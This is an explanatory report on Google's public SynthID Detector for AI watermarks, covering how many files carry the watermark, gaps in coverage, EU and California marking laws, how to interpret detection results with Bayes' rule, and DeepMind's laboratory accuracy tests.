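Google has published three totals since it announced the portal. ITdaily reported the first, Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026) reported the second, and Constantin reported the third.

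| Date | Images and videos | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Over 10 billion items of all kinds | No separate figure |
| May 2026 | Over 100 billion | 60,000 years |
| October 2026 | Over 180 billion | 240,000 years |

The total number of watermarked files is growing faster. It rose by roughly 250 million files a day between the announcements of May 2025 and May 2026, and by about 570 million a day from then until 7 October. Audio quadrupled in those last 141 days, an increase of almost 1,300 years of sound a day. These rates are approximate, since Google rounds its totals and the first one may include audio and text. It is also unclear whether the later totals include partners' files.

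To turn the count into coverage, one would need to divide the number of marked files by the number of all AI files, marked and unmarked. Google can count what its encoder processes, but it has no comparable record of what other people's software produces. The same 180 billion marked files are compatible with very different answers:

| Hypothetical number of unmarked AI files | Share of AI files with the watermark |
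|---|---|
| 20 billion | 90% |
| 180 billion | 50% |
| 1.8 trillion | 9% |

Google's total of watermarked files could keep growing while the share of AI-generated media that carries the watermark fell. This would happen if unmarked AI files increased at a faster rate than marked ones.

Google's count also includes many files that never leave the device or account where someone made them, because Google counts files when its software marks them. A person may generate twenty versions of a picture and post one. Suppose people made 180 billion marked files and 20 billion unmarked ones, but posted 1% of the marked files and 20% of the unmarked ones. The watermark would be on 90% of all the files made but only 31% of those posted (1.8 billion out of 5.8 billion).

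A survey of how many image generators add watermarks would help to identify gaps, but it wouldn't show what percentage of AI-generated images carry one, because a single popular service may produce more pictures than hundreds of small ones together. Coverage also differs by medium and by purpose. Someone who wants to deceive people has a reason to choose a generator that leaves no watermark, so coverage could be much lower among deliberate fakes than among holiday pictures and advertisements.

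### What goes unmarked

Some large companies watermark their media with systems that SynthID Detector cannot read. Meta adds its own watermark, Content Seal, to material from its AI tools, including the image generator Muse Image. Its public checker covers images, video and audio, though Reuters found in July that cropping could defeat it. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, combines invisible watermarks with Content Credentials. According to EBU Spotlight, TikTok's preview checker covers images and videos from TikTok, the video editor CapCut and three other ByteDance tools: Dreamina, Hypic and Pippit.

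These files can in principle be identified, but only by someone who tries the right website. A reporter with an anonymous video would have to upload it to Google's, Meta's and TikTok's checkers in turn, and each company has its own size limits. EBU Spotlight reported that Meta's limit for videos was 50 MB, half of TikTok's. A clip that fits one checker may need further compression for another, which can weaken the signal the reporter is looking for.

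*Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* notes that many publicly available models add no watermark. New partnerships can reduce their number, but only if the developers want to take part.

Watermarking is harder to ensure with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, known as weights, so that anyone can run a copy on their own computer. SynthID's image encoder is separate software, so a person running their own copy of an image generator can leave it out. A developer could include a watermarking program with the download, but users could delete it.

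Google has not released SynthID's image encoder for developers of open-weight models to use, and anyone with a private copy could study and forge the watermark more easily. To use SynthID, these developers would need a hosted service or another arrangement that kept users from getting the encoder, and neither would control the copies of the models that people run themselves.

Files made before a company adopted SynthID also lack the watermark. OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to images in 2024 but SynthID only in May 2026, so an earlier picture that has lost its credentials may now carry no OpenAI signal. OpenAI audio from before 31 July 2026 and Apple edits made before version 27.2 have no SynthID watermark either. People can repost these files for years, so the watermarked share of the AI media they see online will rise more slowly than the watermarked share of the companies' new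 output.

A current tool from a participating company can still produce an unmarked file. Google's researchers allow for skipping nearly uniform pictures, and OpenAI excludes unsupported products and export paths. Companies on the partner list therefore put SynthID in some of their media, and whether a particular file should carry it depends on the product and date.

### Text

AI companies began to watermark more text in 2026, but SynthID Detector cannot check this text. In August, 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, would watermark text and images from all its future models worldwide. PPC Land reports that Anthropic chose its own text watermark instead of SynthID. On 5 October, OpenAI announced that it was extending its provenance work to text in the European Union to comply with the EU's AI Act. It offers text checks only to developers who apply for access.

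## What the law requires of AI companies

Since August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required AI companies to mark the media their systems produce so that software can recognise it. The EU's AI Act covers images, video, audio and text. California's AI Transparency Act leaves out text, but it also requires each company to give the public a free tool for checking its media.

Google opened SynthID Detector a week after California revised its rules for detection tools and eight weeks before an EU deadline, but the timing doesn't show that either law caused the launch. Google DeepMind attributes the launch to its tests with journalists and media professionals, and Google had offered checks in the Gemini app for months before either law applied.

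### The EU's marking rule

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the EU market, to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. Their method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art. A company could use a watermark, signed metadata or both, because the article doesn't prescribe a method.

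The rule exempts AI that only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's material or its meaning. Automatically brightening a photograph would presumably be exempt, but removing a person from it probably would not.

The EU changed the timetable shortly before the rule took effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published on 24 July. It came into force on 27 July, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from Slovenia's communications regulator. The new dates, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains them, depend on when a company put its system on the market:

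- for systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the deadline was 2 December 2026;
- for systems launched on or after 2 August, the rule applies from the start.

An image generator launched in June therefore had four extra months, while one launched in September had none. Both dates have now passed. Companies don't have to label content published before the rules applied, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Unmarked pictures from earlier years can therefore keep circulating under this rule.

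FEDIL puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so Google's maximum fine would be in the billions of euros.

Article 50(2) requires "detectable" output but doesn't expressly require a public website for checking it. A company might argue that a mark only its own software can read is enough. The interoperability requirement weakens that argument. Anyone can build a checker for Content Credentials from the published C2PA standard, whereas Google keeps the SynthID decoder secret. Opening the portal helps Google's case for images, video and audio, but not for text, which the rule covers and the portal doesn't accept.

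The Act separately requires clear labels to inform the audience about deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). A hidden watermark cannot meet this requirement by itself, because viewers would have to check the file to learn that it was AI-generated.

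### What the code of practice adds

The European Commission published its final code of practice on marking and labelling on 10 June 2026. The code is voluntary, but Article 50 binds Google whether or not it signs. Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026), so even companies that don't sign have a reason to follow it.

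The first draft, from December 2025, was based on the view that no single marking technique is sufficient. It called for companies to combine metadata with an imperceptible watermark and, where necessary, to add fingerprinting or logging, which let a company recognise its output by comparing a file with stored records. It also called for a free interface or a publicly available detector from each company.

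The European Commission (2026) took comments on a second draft until 30 March, so the final wording may differ from the first, but the detection rules probably stayed close to California's. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the working group responsible for the detection rules describe the European rules as "aligned" with the California Act.

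Content Credentials and watermarks complement each other, because Content Credentials hold more detail and watermarks are harder to remove. SynthID Detector reads only the watermark.

### California's duty to offer a checker

California enacted its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for online platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and recorders. A third law, SB 1000, rewrote much of the Act with immediate effect on 30 September 2026.

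Before SB 1000, the Act applied only to companies whose AI systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. It now applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists this among "various minor adjustments", but it means that a student who puts a small image generator online may now have the same basic duties as Google.

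The enacted text, which CalMatters publishes in its database of state legislation, calls the required checker a "disclosure verification tool". The provider must offer it free of charge, and it must:

- let users assess whether the provider's AI created or altered an image, video or audio file;
- show any "system provenance data" it detects, such as the type of system that made the file;
- be open to the public, although the provider may set reasonable limits to protect its security or prevent malicious use;
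- let users upload a file or give a web address;
- support technology, "including an application programming interface", that lets people use the tool without visiting the provider's website.

Providers must also collect feedback on how well the tool works and use that feedback when improving the tool. They may not require people to give personal information to use the tool, or collect or keep such information from users and their files, beyond what is "strictly necessary" to comply with the Act.

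SB 1000 also lets a provider send users to another company's checker. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists this among the main changes. The outside tool must meet the same conditions and recognise the provider's marks, and users must be able to find it easily from within the AI system. SynthID's partners could therefore rely on Google's portal if it complies. A link on a support page, like Apple's, would probably not be enough unless Apple also put one in the apps.

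In August, before SB 1000, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven of the providers it examined appeared to have no dedicated public checker, so they seemed not to be meeting the legal requirement. The sample included avatar and audio companies as well as general chatbots. Some of the seven might now comply by directing users to a suitable outside tool.

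### What the hidden mark must contain

California requires both the checker and a hidden mark, which the Act calls a latent disclosure. As far as is technically feasible, the mark must convey, directly or through a link to a permanent website, the provider's name, the AI system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. It must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", and compatible with widely recognised industry standards.

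A watermark could hold these details in compressed form. SynthID-O, the version for outside companies, carries 136 bits. A time accurate to the second would take 32 bits and an identifier could take 64, leaving 40 for codes for the company, the model, its version and whether it created or altered the file. This layout would leave no room for error correction. A company could instead store only an identifier in the watermark and keep the other details in an online record, if a court accepted that as a link. Google has not published what its own watermarks contain.

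Content Credentials may be too easy to remove to satisfy the California rule on their own, and SynthID may not count as compatible with industry standards because its method is secret. A company that uses both therefore has a stronger legal position than one that relies on either alone.

The Act exempts "minor modifications", including cropping, resizing, sharpening and changes of colour or brightness. The exemption depends on the type of edit, not its size. Using AI to change one digit on a receipt isn't on the list, so a company whose watermark missed that edit would have to argue that marking it was not technically feasible.

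The Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million, which is a serious sum for a small developer but not for Google.

### How the portal compares with California's conditions

The table compares the statutory text with the portal's features, including the terms Rijo reported at its launch. The last column is an interpretation of the statute, and a court could disagree with it.

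| California's condition | SynthID Detector | Does it appear to fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Free of charge | Free | Yes |
| Open to the public, with reasonable limits for security | Open worldwide, with daily limits | Probably |
| Access without unnecessary personal information | Requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Doubtful |
| Upload or web address | Accepts uploads | Probably |
| Use from outside the provider's website | Bans bulk checks by software | Doubtful |
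| No unnecessary keeping of personal information | Deletes the upload but keeps a media signature for 24 hours | Unclear |
| Display of system provenance data | Reports the watermark, with a label such as "made or edited with Google AI" | Unclear |
| No language specified for the tool | English only | Yes |

The sign-in requirement is the clearest problem. An email address or account name is personal information under California privacy law, and a checker can work without either. Google's best defence is security. Accounts let it enforce the daily limits that hinder attackers, and the Act permits reasonable limits against demonstrable risks. Google would still need to explain why a less intrusive limit wouldn't work. The Gemini app has the same problem because it also requires users to sign in.

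The rule on outside access is ambiguous. If "including an application programming interface" makes an API compulsory, Google needs one that ordinary users can call. Its Content Detection API was still in preview in May, when Tech Newsday reported that SynthID had no public API. A public release could meet the requirement. If an API is only one example of suitable technology, the checks in Chrome may be enough, because people can use them while viewing someone else's website. The portal's ban on bulk checks is easier to defend, since the Act doesn't require unlimited use.

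Whether Google can keep the media signature depends on what the signature contains and why Google keeps it. The signature alone might reveal nothing about a person. If Google links it to a user's account, the record also shows what that person checked, which looks much more like personal information. Google could justify keeping the signature for 24 hours if it needs it to spot repeated attacks, but the short period alone does not make keeping it "strictly necessary."

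The label "made or edited" also doesn't fit well with the new law, which since 30 September has required the hidden mark to show whether AI created the content or altered it. If Google's watermark contains that information, the portal should arguably display it. The information may instead be only in the Content Credentials, which Gemini reads but the portal doesn't. Gemini detects only Google's own SynthID marks, but that doesn't matter here because the Act only requires a provider to check output from its own systems.

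Google's services together therefore meet more of the criteria than the portal alone. But the Act requires "a" tool that meets "all" of them, so spreading the features across Gemini, Chrome and the portal might not be enough.

### China and India

California's rules centre on a free public checker, while China and India rely more on labels that people can see or hear. China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require visible or audible labels on AI media that could mislead the public, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. India's amended IT rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require prominent labels and, where technically feasible, permanent metadata or another record of origin. They also require large social networks to ask users to declare synthetic uploads and to take technical steps to verify the answers.

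### Can mandatory marking stop deliberate deception?

The main objection to these laws is that people who intend to deceive will use tools that don't comply, such as open-weight models that don't mark their output or services in countries that don't enforce such rules. Most marked files would then come from honest users, while the most harmful fakes would stay unmarked. The laws might even help fraudsters if people came to assume that a picture without a mark was genuine.

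Supporters reply that a marking rule can be useful without catching everyone. In the findings that open SB 1000, California's lawmakers say they want an information ecosystem in which consumers can verify where content came from. Also, many people who mislead others with a fake didn't make it. Someone with no reason to avoid a watermark may make a joke video with an ordinary app, and a stranger may later repost it as news without knowing the watermark is there.

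AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* summarises another California rule, which bars sites that host AI models from distributing systems that break the marking requirements. This duty begins on 1 January 2027, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. SB 1000 adds that if a company knows an identifiable licensee has modified its model so that it no longer complies, the company has 72 hours to end the licence or send a warning. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the model or stop using it, and to report which it did.

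These rules should make unmarked tools harder to find, but the licensing rule doesn't help when an anonymous person downloads a model and removes its watermark. The Act expressly exempts companies from monitoring what licensees do, and California cannot recall copies that people already have. The EU rule has the same practical weakness, even though open-source systems covered by Article 50 are not exempt from the AI Act.

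The objection has led to little organised opposition to California's latest changes. In April 2026, a California Legislature committee analysis of SB 1000 listed two supporters, Transparency Coalition.AI and ForensicVB, and no timely opposition, though it predates the bill's final amendments. Whether the rules will work depends largely on how many deceptive files come from mainstream tools, which nobody has measured well.

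The strongest part of California's approach may be its rule for real photographs. From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and recorders will have to offer hidden records of origin in what their devices capture. People could then look for evidence that a picture came from a camera, which a fraudster cannot supply just by choosing an AI tool that adds no watermark. These records will take years to become common, because most people will still be using older devices when the duty begins.

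## What a result can prove

A "watermark detected" result is strong evidence that AI made or edited at least part of a file. "Watermark not detected" is much weaker evidence that AI wasn't involved, because many AI tools don't add the watermark. Users can work out how much each result should change their estimate with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

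The calculation has to allow for AI files that never had a watermark, because the software doesn't look for any other sign of AI.

### From a watermark to the chance of AI

The calculation needs four numbers:

- p, the chance before the check that AI made or edited the file;
- c, coverage (the watermarked share of AI-made or AI-edited files);
- s, the true positive rate, the share of watermarked files in which the detector finds the watermark;
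- f, the false positive rate, the share of unwatermarked files that the detector wrongly flags.

An AI file can get a "detected" result in two ways. It may have a watermark that the software finds, which has probability c × s. Or it may have no watermark and the software reports one by mistake, which has probability (1 − c) × f. Together:

P(detected | AI) = cs + (1 − c)f

The vertical bar means "given that". A file that no AI tool has touched has no watermark, unless somebody forged one, so the portal flags it only by mistake:

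P(detected | no AI) = f

Bayes' rule turns these around to give the chance of AI after each result. Writing d for cs + (1 − c)f:

P(AI | detected) = pd ÷ [pd + (1 − p)f]

P(AI | not detected) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Google has published none of these numbers for the portal, so the values used here, c = 0.4, s = 0.95 and f = 0.001, are assumptions. The value of c is a guess, f is the rate DeepMind used in its laboratory tests, and s is a little lower than those tests suggest.

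With these inputs, d is 0.38 + 0.0006, or 0.3806. Suppose people check 10,000 files and AI made or edited half of them (p = 0.5). The expected results are:

| Kind of file | Number | Detected | Not detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with watermark | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 |
| AI, no watermark | 3,000 | 3 | 2,997 |
| No AI | 5,000 | 5 | 4,995 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,908 | 8,092 |

Of the 1,908 files that the portal flags, 1,903 involve AI, so a "detected" result raises the chance that a file involves AI from 50% to about 99.7%. Of the 8,092 that it doesn't flag, 3,097 involve AI, so a "not detected" result lowers the chance only to about 38%.

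### The starting probability

The same result can justify different conclusions about different files. If AI made or edited only one file in 100 (p = 0.01), a file with a "detected" result has about a 79% chance of being AI-made or AI-edited, because genuine files far outnumber AI files and the software flags some of them by mistake.

| Chance of AI before the check | After "detected" | After "not detected" |
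|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 27.6% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 79.4% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 97.7% | 6.4% |
| 25% | 99.2% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 38.3% |
| 90% | 99.97% | 84.8% |

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives a similar example of an imaginary detector that finds 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. A positive result is right 95% of the time if half the essays come from AI, but only about 16% of the time if 1% do. The watermark detector in the example above finds only 38% of AI files, but its positive results are far more reliable when 1% of files come from AI, because its false positive rate is 50 times lower.

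The same calculation works with odds. With the assumed inputs, an AI file is about 381 times as likely as a non-AI file to get a "detected" result (0.3806 ÷ 0.001), so odds of 1 to 99 become 381 to 99, a probability of about 79%. A "not detected" result multiplies the odds by 0.62. These multipliers don't depend on p, so two people who disagree about how suspicious a picture looked can still agree on how much the result should change their odds. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) separates the prior from the multiplier in the same way for text watermarks, where the prior affects only the final odds and the decision based on them.

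That decision also depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If a newspaper considers it 99 times as harmful to call a genuine photograph fake as to miss a fake, it should call a photograph fake only when the chance that it is AI-generated is above 99%. With the assumed inputs, a "detected" result is enough if that chance was above about 21% before the test. If it was lower, the newspaper needs more evidence.

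The correct value of p depends on which images someone is checking. A social network that scanned every upload would start from a low value, while a reporter would start from a higher one, because reporters check pictures that already look wrong. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks, which suggests a rough p of 0.25 for suspicious material. The charity checks many kinds of claims, though, so the figure for pictures alone could be quite different.

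### Why coverage limits a negative result

A more accurate detector would hardly improve the 38% figure. If it found every watermark (s = 1), the chance that the content is AI-generated after a "not detected" result would fall only to 37.5%. If s stayed at 0.95 but coverage rose to 0.9, that chance would fall to about 13%.

The 10,000 files show why. Of the 3,097 AI files that the portal doesn't flag, 2,997 have no watermark, and the software missed a watermark in only 100. Perfect detection would remove those 100 and leave the rest. The next table keeps p at 0.5 and f at 0.001 and gives the chance of AI after a "not detected" result:

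| Coverage | Finds 95% of watermarks | Finds every watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 47.5% | 47.4% |
| 40% | 38.3% | 37.5% |
| 90% | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 4.8% | 0% |

A formula that Schnell applies to text detectors explains this limit more generally. When two sources are equally likely, the lowest error rate any detector can achieve is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the sources' outputs are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A detector that looks only for a watermark can't distinguish an unmarked AI picture from an ordinary photograph, so TV is close to 0 and the lowest possible error rate is close to 50%. At 40% coverage, someone who judged all 10,000 files by the portal's result alone would misjudge 31% of them. A perfect decoder would reduce that only to 30%.

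Coverage also depends on which generator the reporter suspects. If a reporter thinks a picture came either from a camera or from one particular AI product that always adds SynthID, c is 1, and a "not detected" result lowers the chance that the picture is AI-generated from 50% to about 5%. Accuracy now matters a great deal, because if heavy editing had reduced s to 0.8, the chance would be about 17%. If the reporter instead suspects an open-weight generator that adds no watermark, c is 0 and the chance stays at 50%.

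Another company's detector helps to the extent that it covers other AI tools. Suppose an equally accurate detector reads a different watermark, found in a further 20% of AI files. Negative results from both would lower the chance that the file is AI-generated from 50% to about 30%. Uploading the same file to SynthID Detector twice adds almost no information, since the same software is likely to make the same mistake.

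### False alarms at scale

If people checked a million files without the watermark in a day and the false positive rate were 0.1%, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. Google's other products already receive at least a million checks a day, though some of those files do have the watermark and the real false positive rate may be much lower.

The errors might not be spread evenly. If the processing in a popular phone camera produced a pattern that the decoder wrongly detected as a watermark, owners of that phone could get many of the false alarms. They would also struggle to clear themselves, because uploading the same picture again would probably give the same result.

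People can also search for errors. Suppose a politician's opponents check 2,000 genuine photographs of the politician. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the detector has about an 86% chance of flagging at least one. The opponents could then publish a flagged result and leave out the rest. The portal's daily limits and ban on bulk checking make this harder for one person, but a large group could share the work.

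The false detection rate, f, greatly affects how convincing a positive result is. For a file with a 1% chance of being AI-generated before the check, a "detected" result raises that chance to 28% when f is one in 100, 79% when f is one in 1,000, and 99.97% when f is one in a million. Google describes false detections as very rare, which could fit either one in 1,000 or one in a million.

Outsiders would need to check many files to learn how often the detector raises false alarms. According to *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), testers relying on observation alone must check 3,688 independent unmarked files without a false alarm to show that the false positive rate is below one in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, they would still see no false alarms in that many files about 2.5% of the time. The Gemini app limits users to ten images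 a day, so one person would need just over a year to run the test. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3.7 million files.

A company can avoid this problem by checking for a specific hidden message. If the message is 20 bits long and each bit read from an unmarked picture is like a fair coin toss, the chance of a complete match is about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰). However, according to *SynthID-Image*, the bits a decoder reads usually don't behave like fair coin tosses.

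DeepMind's researchers also suggest requiring a match with a stored fingerprint as well as a watermark. This is meant to stop forgeries, but it would also reduce accidental errors. If one unmarked file in 1,000 passed the watermark test and one in 100 independently resembled a stored file, only about ten in a million unmarked files would pass both tests. But the company would miss watermarked files whose fingerprints it hadn't kept.

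All these figures describe errors by the watermark software. A complete service can have a higher error rate. For example, *Warning* (Schenk, 2026) reports that the Gemini chatbot appeared to mix up results for different files in the same chat.

### AI-made, AI-edited and misleading

The portal provides evidence about whether AI created or altered any part of a file. It can't determine whether AI made the whole file or whether the file gives people a false idea of what happened, so even a correct result can mislead someone who confuses these questions.

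If a photographer sharpens a real picture of a protest with an AI tool that adds SynthID, the portal correctly reports a watermark. AI changed the file, but the protest took place and the picture may represent it fairly. But if the software invents readable characters on a blurred number plate, the sharpened picture could lead someone to the wrong car.

Suppose someone posts an unedited photograph of a 2019 flood and captions it as a flood in another city yesterday. The portal correctly reports no watermark because no AI was involved, but the post is false. A reverse image search, which Google recommends on its Gemini help page, is much more useful here because it may find the 2019 original.

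| File | Did AI touch it? | Did AI make all of it? | Does it mislead? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photo sharpened with a SynthID tool | Yes | No | Usually not | Detected |
| Unedited photo with a false caption | No | No | Yes | Not detected |
| AI illustration from a SynthID tool, clearly labelled | Yes | Yes | No | Detected |
| Photo from which a SynthID tool removed a witness | Yes | No | Yes | Detected |
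| Invented news photo from a tool with no watermark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not detected |

The sharpened protest photo and the picture with the missing witness get the same result, although only the second hides something important. Altered photographs can matter as much as invented ones. For example, The Intercept (2026) reported that the White House posted an AI-altered arrest photo.

The probability that AI made the whole picture can be far lower than the probability that AI was involved. Suppose a file initially has a 10% chance of being wholly AI-generated, a 40% chance of being an AI-edited photograph and a 50% chance of involving no AI. If coverage and accuracy are the same for generated and edited files, a "detected" result raises the chance of AI involvement to 99.7%, but the chance that the file is wholly AI-generated to only about 20%. That gap is likely to grow as more phones add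 the watermark to edited photos.

A "not detected" result doesn't rule out editing either, because SynthID may miss a small change. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) gives the example of changing the colour of one flower in the background. SynthID's coverage is lower for such edits than for whole pictures from Google.

Whether a file misleads depends on its caption, its context and what the person posting it claims. OpenAI says on its help page that a positive result doesn't confirm that content is accurate, unedited, legally owned or presented in the right context, or identify who made it or why. If AI-generated fakes are nearly a quarter of Full Fact's work, about three-quarters concerns something else, and a watermark check would settle few of those cases.

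### The case for a public detector

Constantin quotes Google's argument that opening the portal helps people make "informed decisions about what to trust". Positive results support this argument well. A hidden watermark is of little use to people who receive a picture if only the watermark's maker can read it. Public access lets a reader, a rival newspaper or the person in the picture repeat a check instead of taking someone's word for it. In the example with 10,000 files, the portal correctly flags 1,903 AI files and raises five false alarms. A single positive result can also expose a hoax quickly. Snopes used one to debunk a viral hospital picture of Senator Mitch McConnell, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*.

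The main argument against the portal is that people will treat "not detected" as a certificate of authenticity, as the Polish columnist Dariusz Hałas predicts in iMagazine's *Detektor SynthID od Google to pułapka. Da złośliwym aktorom najlepszy certyfikat autentyczności* (2026). Someone spreading a fake could then say that Google's official detector had found nothing. Hałas also makes the familiar objection that people who intend to deceive will choose tools that don't add a watermark.

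Hałas goes too far in calling the detector useless against deliberate disinformation. The McConnell picture had the watermark and still went viral, so at least some deceptive images come from mainstream tools. But Hałas is right about negative results, and public access may make the problem worse. A forger can now check versions of a fake before posting and publish one that the portal doesn't flag. If everyone behind the 5,000 AI files in the example did this, all 5,000 would get a "not detected" result, as would 4,995 genuine files. A file with that result would then have about a 50% chance of being AI-generated, the same as before the check, and repeating the check wouldn't change that.

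The portal also gives little help to a photographer falsely accused of faking a picture. A "not detected" result lowers a 50% suspicion only to 38%, which won't persuade many doubters. The original camera file, other shots of the same scene or valid Content Credentials would be much better evidence.

The harm from negative results depends on how people read them. Someone who treats all 8,092 unflagged files in the example as genuine will be wrong about 3,097 of them. Research on labels gives some reason for concern. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect", in which unlabelled items gain credibility when others carry warnings. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study, reports that AI labels made participants more likely to believe misleading claims illustrated with human-made images. Google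 could reduce the risk by adding a short warning to the negative result, such as "AI may still have made this file", because people who share a screenshot of the result will usually leave out the FAQ.

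## Laboratory tests of accuracy

In Google's main published test, SynthID's decoder found 99.72% of the watermarks in heavily edited photographs when set to wrongly flag one in 1,000 unwatermarked pictures. The next best watermark scored 83.37%. Both figures come from the paper *SynthID-Image*, in which Google DeepMind tested SynthID-O, the version for partner companies. Google has published no accuracy rate for the public portal, and outside researchers have tested SynthID's image watermark only on a small scale.

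### How DeepMind ran the test

The researchers took 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection for computer vision research, and resized them to 512 by 512 pixels. They chose realistic photographs because they consider these the most likely source of misinformation. They added each watermark to the photographs, applied their 30 everyday edits and counted how often the matching decoder still detected the watermark.

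DeepMind compared SynthID-O with seven freely available watermarking systems: StegaStamp, two versions of Adobe's TrustMark, Microsoft's InvisMark, and three from Meta (the Watermark Anything Model, or WAM, and two versions of Video Seal). It ran each of the seven with its developers' default settings.

The researchers tested every edit in two ways. In the "random" setting, software picked the strength of the edit from a range that people had judged reasonable. In the "worst" setting, it used the most severe strength, usually one end of that range.

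So "worst" means the strongest version of an ordinary edit, not the hardest picture or the most damaging edit possible. Full strength isn't always the hardest setting for the software, since WAM detected 84.00% of its watermarks after colour edits at full strength but only 81.29% at random strengths. The test also doesn't measure deliberate removal or forgery, which research has shown to be possible with watermarks of this kind.

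### What the 99.72% measures

The table gives the share of watermarks that each decoder found. WAM was the runner-up overall.

| Kind of edit | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, full strength | WAM, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% | 84.00% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100% |
| Overlaid text and logos | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality, such as compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.38% |
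| Spatial, such as crops and rotations | 99.98% | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Combined edits | 99.96% | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| All 30 edits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 83.37% |

On average across all 30 edits at full strength, SynthID-O missed 28 watermarks in every 10,000 edited pictures, while WAM missed 1,663, about 60 times as many.

Combined edits must account for more than four-fifths of SynthID-O's misses, because it missed at most 0.04% in every other category. When these edits were applied at full strength, it missed about one watermark in 50. Combined edits are also the closest category to what happens online, where people may crop a picture, add a caption and save it again.

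DeepMind chose the 0.1% false positive rate. It adjusted each system's threshold until the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of unwatermarked pictures, averaged over the 30 edits at full strength. The rate for individual edits could differ widely from this average. In the extreme case, a detector could flag 3% of unwatermarked pictures after one edit and none after the other 29.

SynthID-O also led at other image sizes. When the researchers kept the photographs at their original sizes, which averaged about 469 by 387 pixels, it still found more than 97% of watermarks at full strength and beat the runner-up by 17 percentage points. At each system's preferred size, it scored 99.72% again, against 79.38% for WAM.

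The hidden message was more fragile than the watermark. After combined edits at full strength, the decoder read 89.46% of the message's bits correctly. DeepMind doesn't report how often all 136 bits were read correctly. If the portal uses the message to identify whose AI made a picture, it might detect the watermark in a badly damaged file but not reliably identify the company.

### Could people see the mark?

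For the visibility test, raters looked for flaws in 1,000 Imagen pictures, each 1536 by 1536 pixels, with or without a watermark. The 250 prompts covered 25 kinds of image, including logos, pixel art and pencil drawings. The researchers mixed in ten pictures with obvious flaws and discarded the ratings of anyone who correctly identified fewer than 70% of them.

SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws, followed by Video Seal 1.0, InvisMark and WAM. Video Seal 0.0 and TrustMark-Q scored well on automatic quality measures, but people rated them poorly. DeepMind also reports that every watermark except SynthID did poorly when trained raters compared watermarked pictures side by side with the originals.

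This visibility test included flat and simple images, but the survival test used only photographs, so the 99.72% figure doesn't measure how well the watermark survives in a logo or pixel art.

### Why the portal's accuracy is still unknown

DeepMind chose the test photographs, the edits and their strengths, and it trained SynthID to survive a wide range of edits. If the training edits overlapped with the test edits, as seems likely, SynthID-O had an advantage over rivals designed to survive different edits.

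Meta's results suggest that the choice of edits matters a great deal. *Pixel Seal* (2025), which introduces a newer Meta watermark of the same name, reports results for six of the seven watermarks that were compared with SynthID-O, but not for SynthID itself. Google and Meta both measured the share of message bits each decoder read correctly after combined edits, where guessing would give 50%.

| Watermark | DeepMind's combined edits, random strength | Meta's combined edits |
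|---|---|---|
| WAM | 93% | 62% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 79% | 69% |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 75% | 74% |
| TrustMark-Q | 74% | 54% |
| TrustMark-P | 59% | 52% |
| InvisMark | 57% | 94% |

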